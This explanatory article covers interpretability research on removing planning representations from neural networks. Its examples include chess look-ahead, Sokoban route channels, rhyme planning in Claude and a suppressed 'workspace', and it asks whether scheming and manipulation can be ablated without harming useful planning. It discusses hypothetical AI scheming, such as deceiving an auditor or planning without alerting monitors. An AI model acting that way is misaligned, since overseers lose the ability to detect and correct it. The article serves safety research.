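# What AI models lose when the internal representations behind multi-step planning are removed

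## What does it mean to remove a planning representation, and how is the cost measured?

A planning representation is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that encodes an intended later outcome, or an intermediate step towards one, and influences what the network does before it reaches that point. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain such patterns, and researchers have recently learned to find, alter and delete some of them. They do this partly to learn what a pattern does, by deleting it and observing what fails, and partly for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model which plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output. Being able to remove that sort of planning would be useful, but how useful depends on which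 other abilities the model loses with it.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before running again. The numbers it computes during a forward pass are called activations, and they vary with the input. The model also has weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while it runs.

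Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer l (leaving out a rescaling step) as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here h is the residual stream, and h′ is the stream after attention has added to it. Attn is the attention module, which mostly moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each layer adds to the stream, the stream's value at any depth is the starting vector plus the contributions of all earlier layers. A later layer can therefore use an intermediate result from an early layer, even if that result never appears in the text. After the last layer,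 a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so a concept usually doesn't sit in one number of the vector. The common working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, which a network could represent with a vector that lies far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", among others. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the vector as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is the vector for one concept. If this is right, removing a concept means subtracting one term from the sum. Some concepts need several directions, which together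 span a subspace.

The claim that a model represents a concept as a direction is often only roughly right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that such claims are well defined only for a specific model, a specific place in it, a stated definition of the concept and a given dataset. Researchers have found a direction that pushes chat models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be all there is to refusal inside the network. Similarly, an experimenter who deletes "the plan" has deleted the part that the search method found, which may not be the whole plan.

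### Reasoning, planning and strategy

Experiments in this area test different abilities, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

Multi-step reasoning is a chain of inferences in which later ones depend on earlier ones. Someone who knows that a parcel went out on Thursday and takes three working days can work out that it will come on Tuesday. Similarly, a language model given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to identify the spider before it can answer "eight". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found "spider" in a Claude model's activations, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

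Multi-step planning is narrower. It means choosing present actions or words based on later ones, as when a cook who wants dinner on the table at seven puts the potatoes on before the fish. The spider question doesn't involve planning, since no later word governs an earlier one. Writing a rhyming couplet can involve it, because a model may settle on the rhyme for the end of a line and then choose the words that lead up to it.

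Hanna and Ameisen include this backward influence in their definition. They say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce both that word or concept and a context that fits it. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. If the representation of "accountant" pushes the model towards "an", the model is planning on a very small scale. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may be active as early as the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from naming the city. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the representation did not affect the words leading up to "Austin". By this standard, much of what looks like planning is only early knowledge of the answer. *Detecting and Characterizing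 Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires an effect on the words in between.

Strategic reasoning is planning that takes account of how other agents will respond. For example, a woman selling her house asks for more than she would accept because she expects the buyer to haggle. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. *TMGBench* (2024), a set of game-theory tests for language models, gives bidding in advertising auctions as a real-world example. Neither example involves deceit, but strategic reasoning becomes a safety concern when a model plans to withhold information from an overseer, which is scheming, or to exploit a user's weaknesses, which is manipulation.

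*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) identifies the ability to model others' beliefs, intentions and capabilities as a core requirement of strategic reasoning. This ability is one candidate for a component that ordinary planning lacks and that an experimenter might remove separately. The problem with removing it is that an honest negotiator needs it as much as a manipulator does.

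### Ways of taking a representation out

Researchers have to interfere with a representation to learn whether a network uses it. They often look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the concept off the activations, but a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion carried information at the line break that was compatible with a plan, yet what they went on to write depended on the last word token instead.

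The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component or direction from the model's computation. Researchers must put something in its place, and their choice affects the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the options using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations on this prompt encode that the text is English, that the sentence states where something is, and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

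Zero ablation replaces the chosen activation with zeros, deleting everything it carried. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for a network, so later layers may fail simply because their input is unlike anything in training. Mean ablation uses the average activation over many inputs instead. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they share. Resample ablation uses the activation from a run on another input, such as "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the English and the question of location. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice, since the network really produces every replacement value.

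When an experimenter removes a plan by replacing an activation with its counterpart from another input, the choice of that input determines what counts as the plan. If both inputs are couplets, the replacement should remove the particular rhyme but leave the model's tendency to rhyme. Using a counterpart from a page of prose would remove more than the particular rhyme.

Projection is finer than replacing a whole activation, because it removes a single direction. Let v be the direction, scaled to length one. The new activation is

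h − (h·v)v

where h·v, the dot product, measures how far h lies along v. In two dimensions, take h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 3, and subtracting 3v leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v at all. Later layers still receive the rest of the vector.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to h while the model runs, giving h + αv. A negative α weakens the concept, and with α = −1 the component in the example falls from 3 to 2. Unlike projection, steering subtracts the same amount regardless of the component's size. Setting α = −3 would cancel this component exactly, but on a token where the component was only 1, it would leave −2 and push the model towards the opposite of the concept, if the direction has one.

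Both operations can damage more than their target. If a second concept lies partly along v, projecting out v also removes that part of the second concept. This overlap between what one wants to remove and what useful tasks depend on is called entanglement, and it is the most direct way that deleting manipulation could harm planning.

All of these edits happen at run time. The weights stay as they were, so an experimenter can switch the edit off and compare the same model with and without it. The alternative is to change the weights by further training until the representation weakens or stops having its effect. The network can adapt during this training, so it may recover the useful abilities by another route, and the unwanted one as well. A drop in performance under a run-time edit therefore indicates how much the present network relies on the representation, while any drop that remains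 after training indicates how well a network can manage once it has adjusted. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) chose run-time removal in *Amnesic Probing* because they wanted to study the model as it was. Researchers can also combine the two methods. In the Anthropic work, training put ethical concepts into a model's internal representations and its behaviour improved. When the researchers then ablated those representations at run time, most of the improvement disappeared.

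### Measuring what goes with it

An intervention can stop a model from manipulating people simply by making it produce gibberish, so any report of success at removing a behaviour needs at least two numbers. The target effect is the fall in the behaviour that the intervention is meant to remove. The capability cost is the fall in performance on tasks the model should still be able to do. Selectivity is the size of the target effect relative to the capability cost.

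Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so a fall in performance may have little to do with what the experimenter removed. A third measurement therefore comes from a control ablation, which removes random directions, matched in number or size to the chosen ones, to show how much damage any such removal does.

The following figures are invented. A researcher finds some directions that seem to carry manipulation and projects them out.

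| Invented measure | Before | Chosen directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conversations with manipulation | 60% | 10% | not measured |
| Useful planning tasks solved | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 75% | 74% | not measured |

The target effect is 50 percentage points. Performance on useful planning falls by 30 points, and the control accounts for only 2 of them, so about 28 points come from removing these specific directions. Ordinary planning was therefore using whatever the directions encode. Selectivity, the ratio of the target effect to the loss on another task, is 50 to 30 (about 1.7) for useful planning and 50 to 1 for factual knowledge, so the ratio means little unless the tasks are named.

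The last column is missing some figures, including the control for manipulation, so we can't tell how much of the 50 points came from general disruption. Sample size is another weak point. If the planning test had only 100 items, an 80% score would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the control's 2-point effect couldn't be distinguished from zero. It would also be better to draw several sets of random directions, since a single set could be unusually harmless.

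Controls can greatly change how a result should be interpreted. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. They repeatedly trained linear classifiers to detect a property and deleted the directions the classifiers relied on, until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) took 264 directions and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. This is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Removing the grammatical relations between words took 738 directions, out of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and lowered accuracy to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop would have happened whatever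 the deleted directions encoded.

Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could detect where a phrase ended with 83% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Yet deleting this information did not harm word prediction, so the model was not using it at that point in the network.

Later work bears out the need for the control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the same removal method with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, random removal hurt the main task more than the older method's targeted removal did. With the more precise methods this never happened. (Elazar and colleagues use "selectivity" in another sense, for a check in which they hand the deleted information back to the model and see whether performance recovers.)

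Removing even a single direction can harm a model's general performance. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how language models' earlier answers influence their next ones, and deletes one direction tied to that influence at every position of every forward pass. This eliminated the influence, but the damage to general performance varied between models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, worsened most in the models where the direction lay closest to the dominant directions of ordinary text. None of the properties examined predicted the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Minor damage in one model is therefore weak evidence that damage will be minor in another, and what explains the damage on one measure may not explain it on another.

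The choice of which tasks to include in the capability cost is the one most open to error or abuse. Suppose the developer of the invented model runs ten benchmarks, one of planning and nine of factual knowledge, and every factual score falls from 75% to 74%. The average falls from 75.5% to 71.6%, a loss of 3.9 points. With nineteen factual benchmarks the loss would be under 2.5 points, and the developer could report that general capability was almost intact, even though the model had lost more than a third of its ability to solve planning problems. Real models can show a similar gap. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the J-space, a set of internal patterns tied to words the model is disposed to say, MMLU scores hardly moved while accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Measuring the loss in planning therefore requires testing planning directly and reporting the result separately.

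### Two rival predictions

With these measures, experiments could settle the central question of whether researchers can remove strategic reasoning, in particular scheming and manipulation, from a model while keeping its useful planning.

One view is that strategic reasoning uses some representations that ordinary planning doesn't. These might include a representation of what the model's overseer believes, or of the aim of deceiving. If so, some intervention should greatly reduce the target behavior with little loss of capability. In the invented example, it would reduce manipulation from 60% to 10% while useful planning stayed near 78%, the level that random damage produces.

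On the other view, scheming is the same planning ability applied to a particular kind of goal. The network uses the same mechanisms to look ahead, hold intermediate goals and choose steps whether it is planning a train timetable or deceiving an auditor. Weakening those mechanisms weakens both, so a larger reduction in scheming should come with a larger loss of useful planning. A researcher could test this by varying the strength of the edit. If half strength cut manipulation by 25 points and useful planning by 15, and full strength cut them by 50 and 30, useful planning would fall by 0.6 points for every point of manipulation at both strengths.

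The invented result fits the second view, but it also fits the first if the researcher chose poor directions and a better search would have found cleaner ones. A single intervention that works cleanly, on tests that really measure planning, would refute the claim that no such separation is possible. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, and it counts more against separation as more good methods fail in the same way.

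The aim to deceive is hard to place in this division, because a model could use one shared planning ability for everything and still represent that aim along a separate direction. Removing that direction would stop the scheming and leave the planner intact, as the first view predicts, even though the second view would be right about how the planning works. That might be enough for safety, as long as the planner did not arrive at deception again from some other goal. The choice of tests then matters even more. Solitary planning tasks, such as scheduling or route-finding, would miss damage to honest negotiation, so the tests also need to include tasks in which the model has to anticipate other people and has no reason to deceive them.

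## What happens when a network loses one plan rather than the ability to plan?

Games are a good place to start because their rules determine which moves are legal and which sequences win. A researcher who seems to have found a plan inside a game-playing network can compare it with the best line of play, then alter the plan and see what the network does instead.

### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible continuations. They switched off the search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. The network alone picks a move in a single forward pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

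Leela is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so each square has its own residual stream. The researchers guessed that information about a future move would be stored at the squares involved in that move. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not. In one of these puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then mates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move, and it is the reason for the knight sacrifice.

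To remove the third move, the researchers used resample ablation. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations with those from the altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) For comparison, they used the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. The average cut was 0.55, enough to lower a 50% probability to about 37%.

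They also made a much narrower change. A transformer's attention module consists of several heads, each with its own table of numbers that set how much information passes from one position to another. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single number for that transfer to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a far larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. Blocking information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece making that move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

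The controls are good evidence that Leela was using the future move. They don't show how much weaker Leela became as a chess player, because Jenner and colleagues selected positions that had only one winning move and were hard to judge without looking ahead. In a quiet position with three decent moves, losing one line of play might make almost no difference. Leela also gets only one pass per position here, so it has no later chance to recover.

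Cruz found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) that how much Leela looks ahead depends heavily on the position. In some positions the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it represented several possible lines. A network that has already worked out a second line can fall back on it when it loses the first. Failure to solve a puzzle is also an unreliable sign that look-ahead is missing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and attributed such failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead.

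### Changing routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable. Three studies examined the same type of network, called DRC, which learns the game by trial and error without a built-in model of the rules. DRC keeps its activations from one move to the next and runs its three layers several times before each action, which gives it time to revise a plan. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square.

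In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the network's activations for each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each could also predict "never". Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began.

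The researchers then built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other 200 it had to push a box to its target. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

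| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Control | Box goes the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In most columns, the controls' success rate had a standard deviation of 25 points or more across the five sets of random vectors, so some random vectors must have worked rather well. The trained vectors still did far better in most cases. Every success in the table is a solved level, so in those cases losing the plan it would have followed only made the agent take a longer route. The edit helped by also pointing the agent towards the alternative.

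The result is less clear-cut on ordinary levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested an edit that could change any step of the plan on standard hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Forcing a box in a chosen direction worked 49.3% of the time on average. The edits seemed to fail when they would have left a box stuck, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without leaving the box stuck, which raised the rate to 82.5%.

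When the researchers stopped pushing the network towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. It may have worked out the new plan from scratch, using the board. But the researchers had edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently stood, and they suspect that other squares still held information that contradicted the edit, so the network may instead have rebuilt the old plan from what was left. The difference hardly affects the game score, but it matters to anyone who wants a plan to stay deleted, since a more thorough edit might prevent the network from rebuilding an old plan but would not stop it from forming a new one.

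In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed much more than one route. They could read the network's plan without a probe. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of the channels store routes. In one channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. They set the stored values of chosen channels to zero and recomputed them from a single observation, so the channels could respond to the board but could not carry a plan from one step to the next.

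Treating all 59 route channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while treating the other 37 channels this way reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also treated 37 randomly chosen route channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The loss is therefore specific to the channels that store plans. In the two-route levels, the agent kept solving puzzles after losing its preferred route, but when it lost the means of holding any route, it failed more than half of the levels it could otherwise solve.

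Even this left the planner in place, because the network's weights build the routes. Some of them extend a route one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. Negative values at walls spread back along a route and erase dead ends, and where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers disabled this last mechanism in a level with two equally good paths by zeroing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. They also made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, after which an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards could solve a 40 × 40 level. Both interventions change how the network plans, regardless of the route. The first was demonstrated on only one specially built level, so it doesn't measure how much the mechanism contributes to planning.

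### The planned rhyme

Ordinary prose has no best continuation to compare a plan with, but the first line of a rhyming couplet limits how the second can end. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model had chosen "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line.

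The researchers looked for the word with an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features. Most features are zero on a given input, and each should ideally respond to a single concept. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, candidate rhymes were active before the second line began. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" part of the activations, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" at the same point, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with anything in the first line.

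The "habit" result is a very clear case of a network losing a plan but keeping the ability to plan. The first line was still in the prompt, the next line still had to rhyme with it, and another word could complete the rhyme. The "green" result is a little different because the network used the inserted word even though it broke the rhyme. A planned word can apparently shape the rest of the line even when it is a bad choice for the task.

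*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word-piece, an internal direction that makes the model more likely to say it. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the activations' components along the "fight" and "light" directions, leaving the rest unchanged, and the line ended in "morning light". The planned word "light" had influenced the earlier word "morning", which is the backward effect that Hanna and Ameisen require before they call something planning.

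Here, though, the researchers supplied the new plan, and the model wrote a line to fit it. Only the "habit" experiment shows a model coming up with a replacement by itself.

They also swapped strategies, which are more abstract than a word. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending with A, and said the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It then told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch and to answer with one letter. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, the lens mainly showed the one that suited the outcome, with "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy result and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. When the researchers replaced each prompt's strategy directions with those from the other prompt, the model answered B instead of A to the happy prompt and A instead of B to the sad one.

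The model could evidently still carry out either policy, and the edit determined which one it used. But the task involves a single immediate choice and no other agent whose response the model must predict, so despite the word "strategy" it doesn't test the kind of strategic reasoning that scheming requires. The rhyme and the choice task are also worked examples without measured success rates. The researchers did measure success rates for swaps in two-step factual questions, but those involve recall rather than planning.

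### How common is this, and how far ahead does it reach?

Researchers can often read upcoming words from a language model's activations. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested two possible explanations. In the first, called pre-caching, the model does extra work at one position because the result will be useful later. In the second, called "breadcrumbs", the information that helps with the next word also happens to help with later words, so the model isn't preparing for them. The tests included myopic training, which doesn't reward a model at one position for making later positions easier. The results favoured breadcrumbs in small models, about the size of GPT-2, but pre-caching mattered more in larger ones.

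Later work on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, supports the breadcrumb account of why future words are readable. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a linear map to predict words up to five positions past the next one. Features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features directly useful for the next word, and the correlation between pre-caching and contribution was negative at every distance. So a model may do some pre-caching, but a probe that reads future words mostly relies on other features.

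The task also seems to matter. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars and on path-finding problems, then measured how much information their computation before each output carried about later outputs. For the grammars, this information was mainly about the next few tokens, while for path-finding the amount stayed comparatively high further ahead. That makes sense, since the right first turn depends on where the path leads. We can't tell from these measures of shared information what would fail if that information were deleted.

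Researchers have also intervened on models as they write rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?*, the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models relied on the rhyme word in the prompt, not on information stored at the line break. The one exception was Gemma-3-27B, where the information that controls the rhyme moves from the first line's last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads account for about 90% of that move.

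In any of the other models tested, an experimenter could delete a readable "plan" without hurting performance, but this would not show resilience, because the model never used the plan.

Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in the Qwen-3 family. They gave models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete, and the larger models rhymed more than half of the time. The models represented the sound they had to rhyme with and the approaching end of the line. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it. Planning over one or two words was easier to find. In sentences ending in phrases like "an accountant", when the researchers set the features for the coming noun to zero, the model became less likely to write "an".

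It lost almost nothing, however, when the correct article was "a". That is the more common article and the one these models write by default, so they needed the plan only when the default was wrong. A test set of mostly "a" sentences would therefore have hidden most of the harm from deleting the plan. Zeroing random features sometimes did harm, but multiplying random features by five never brought the improvement that multiplying the planning features did.

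*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more evidence of planning, where steering changed both a planned rhyme or answer and the words before it. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the method, because steering adds a plan to the activations, and a model may respond to an inserted plan even if it rarely forms one unaided. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that steering Qwen-3 models towards a chosen word in prose brought out planning that had not appeared when the models wrote couplets.

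*What's the plan?* also points to evidence over longer stretches of text. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes a chain of thought that justifies that answer, so the answer must have influenced the steps before the model stated it. But the bias stays in the prompt, so instead of storing a plan, the model might keep reading the bias from there, as most of the rhyming models did with the rhyme word.

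### Reading a plan without being able to change it

The same problem arises with plans for action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, reasoning in writing before it acted.

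The researchers trained a small decoder to predict the next ten moves from the model's activations. It had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. The best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations recorded just after the written reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations recorded before it. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases from these activations, and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing among four directions would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time.

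That baseline is rather easy to beat, because a sensible route across a grid often continues in the same direction for several squares. A decoder could score well above it by learning common route shapes, with only rough information about where the model and the goal were. The researchers did check whether the decoder was solving the grids by itself. If it had been, bigger decoders should have done consistently better, and they didn't.

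Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to test whether the model used the information their decoder read, by patching in activations from grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the tokens they had probed did not change the model's choice of move. The move changed only when they patched every layer together, and then only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the one just before the action. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is not very different from showing the model another grid, so it can't reveal where a plan is stored. The study leaves open whether the decoded moves are a plan that the model follows, a plan that it stores in several places at once, or a by-product of representing the layout.

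### A plan's content and the capacity to plan

Most of the experiments in which a plan clearly influenced behaviour changed the plan's content, meaning which route, rhyme or option it specified. The ability to plan is whatever produces that content. In the Sokoban network, it consists of the weights that extend, prune and compare routes, and the channels that hold those routes. A network that loses one plan's content can often make another because it still has the machinery for planning and still has the problem as input.

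A little notation makes the difference in cost clear. Let P be the network's performance with its preferred plan, A its performance with the best plan it can still form, and N its performance when it can't plan at all. If the edit does no other damage, then

cost of losing one plan = P − A

cost of losing the capacity = P − N

Having a second-best plan is normally at least as good as having none, so the drop in performance from deleting one plan is only a lower limit on the drop from deleting the network's ability to plan, and may be much smaller.

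Sokoban's scoring illustrates how much more an agent can lose when it loses the ability to plan rather than a single plan. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. Suppose an edit forces a ten-step detour (an invented figure). The agent loses 1 point. If an edit instead leaves the agent unable to plan well enough to finish, the agent misses the 10 points for finishing and at least 1 more for a box that never reached its target, and it keeps losing points for every step until time runs out. That loss is at least eleven times as large, even though both edits "remove planning" in some sense.

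The chess puzzles give a different result because each has only one winning move. With no good alternative, A is close to N, and losing a single line of play greatly reduces Leela's performance. That drop still reflects the position at least as much as Leela's general ability to look ahead, which the patching left intact for the next puzzle. A network can also compensate for damage within the same forward pass. If it does, even a drop as clear as Leela's may understate how much the network relied on what it lost.

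Deleting the representation of one deceptive plan, the simplest remedy for scheming, may not be enough. A model that still has the goal behind the plan and can still look ahead may come up with a different one. None of these experiments tested this, but it is an inference from a Sokoban agent that returned to a better route once the editing stopped, and from a language model that still had "habit" available when it lost "rabbit". Intact useful planning after the deletion wouldn't be very reassuring either, because the edit never touched the part that useful and harmful plans might share.

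In the Sokoban network, a route that solves the level and a route that ruins it use the same 59 channels and differ only in which squares are active. Bush and colleagues could block one route and leave the other available, whereas clearing the channels removes both. Nobody has run the equivalent test on rhyming. An obvious way to try it would be to disable the five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B, see whether the model still rhymes, and measure what else it can no longer do.

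## What does a language model lose when its internal workspace is suppressed?

Clearing the 59 route channels left the Sokoban network unable to carry a route from one step to the next. Language models have no obvious counterpart to those channels, but researchers at Anthropic have found a small group of internal patterns in Claude that holds the intermediate results of reasoning it doesn't write out, and sometimes a planned rhyme. They call this group a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a few items at a time available to many specialised systems. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which they suppressed the most active of these patterns throughout a text. Suppressing them comes closer to removing a capacity than deleting one rhyme does. What the result means depends heavily on how they found the patterns.

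### From a small push to a word

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a slight change in the residual stream affects the model's subsequent output. A tiny change to the stream at layer l and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. For small enough changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix, the Jacobian, can describe it. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final stream changes as one number in the earlier stream changes.

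A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a direction usually does with what it happens to do in that prompt. The researchers therefore averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the model's training data:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Suppose a push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 on every prompt, while an equal push along another raises it by 6 on a single prompt and does nothing on the other 999. The averages are 2 and 0.006, so the second direction all but disappears from the result. (These numbers are invented.)

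The last step multiplies Jₗ by W, the matrix that gives every token its score after the last layer. Each row of WJₗ is a direction at layer l that corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by Jₗ, rescale it, apply W and list the tokens with the highest scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead, because including the final layer sometimes made the lists noisier.

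Since the average includes later positions, the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the earlier layer, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It works fairly well near the end of the network but often gives gibberish in earlier layers. Another older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate steps that the J-lens shows. On multi-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for a hidden intermediate step disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either older method. That is a good reason to prefer the J-lens for ablation, where finding a direction the model uses matters more than predicting its output.

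### What counts as the workspace

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens directions together typically span the entire stream, so removing all of them would leave nothing. The J-space therefore includes only activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

The limit on how many directions can be combined determines how much the J-space covers. In a plane with three directions pointing east, north and south-west, every point is a positive combination of at most two of them, so a limit of two covers the whole plane. With a limit of one, only three rays from the origin are covered. The J-space is similarly thin, and most activations lie some way outside it. The researchers split an activation into its J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

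The number of J-lens directions, 25, was chosen by measurement. Adding directions one at a time improves the reconstruction of an activation, but in the middle layers, after about 25, each new direction typically helps no more than a random one would. These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the directions start to carry meaningful content at about 38 and continue to until about 92. After that, they mostly reflect the word the model is about to produce.

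Twenty-five active directions do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any comma across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the list was all animals, nearly all 80 animal words were present within the first few items, including animals the model had not read yet. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest that extracting output tokens inflates the count, since several tokens may describe facets of one object or scene.

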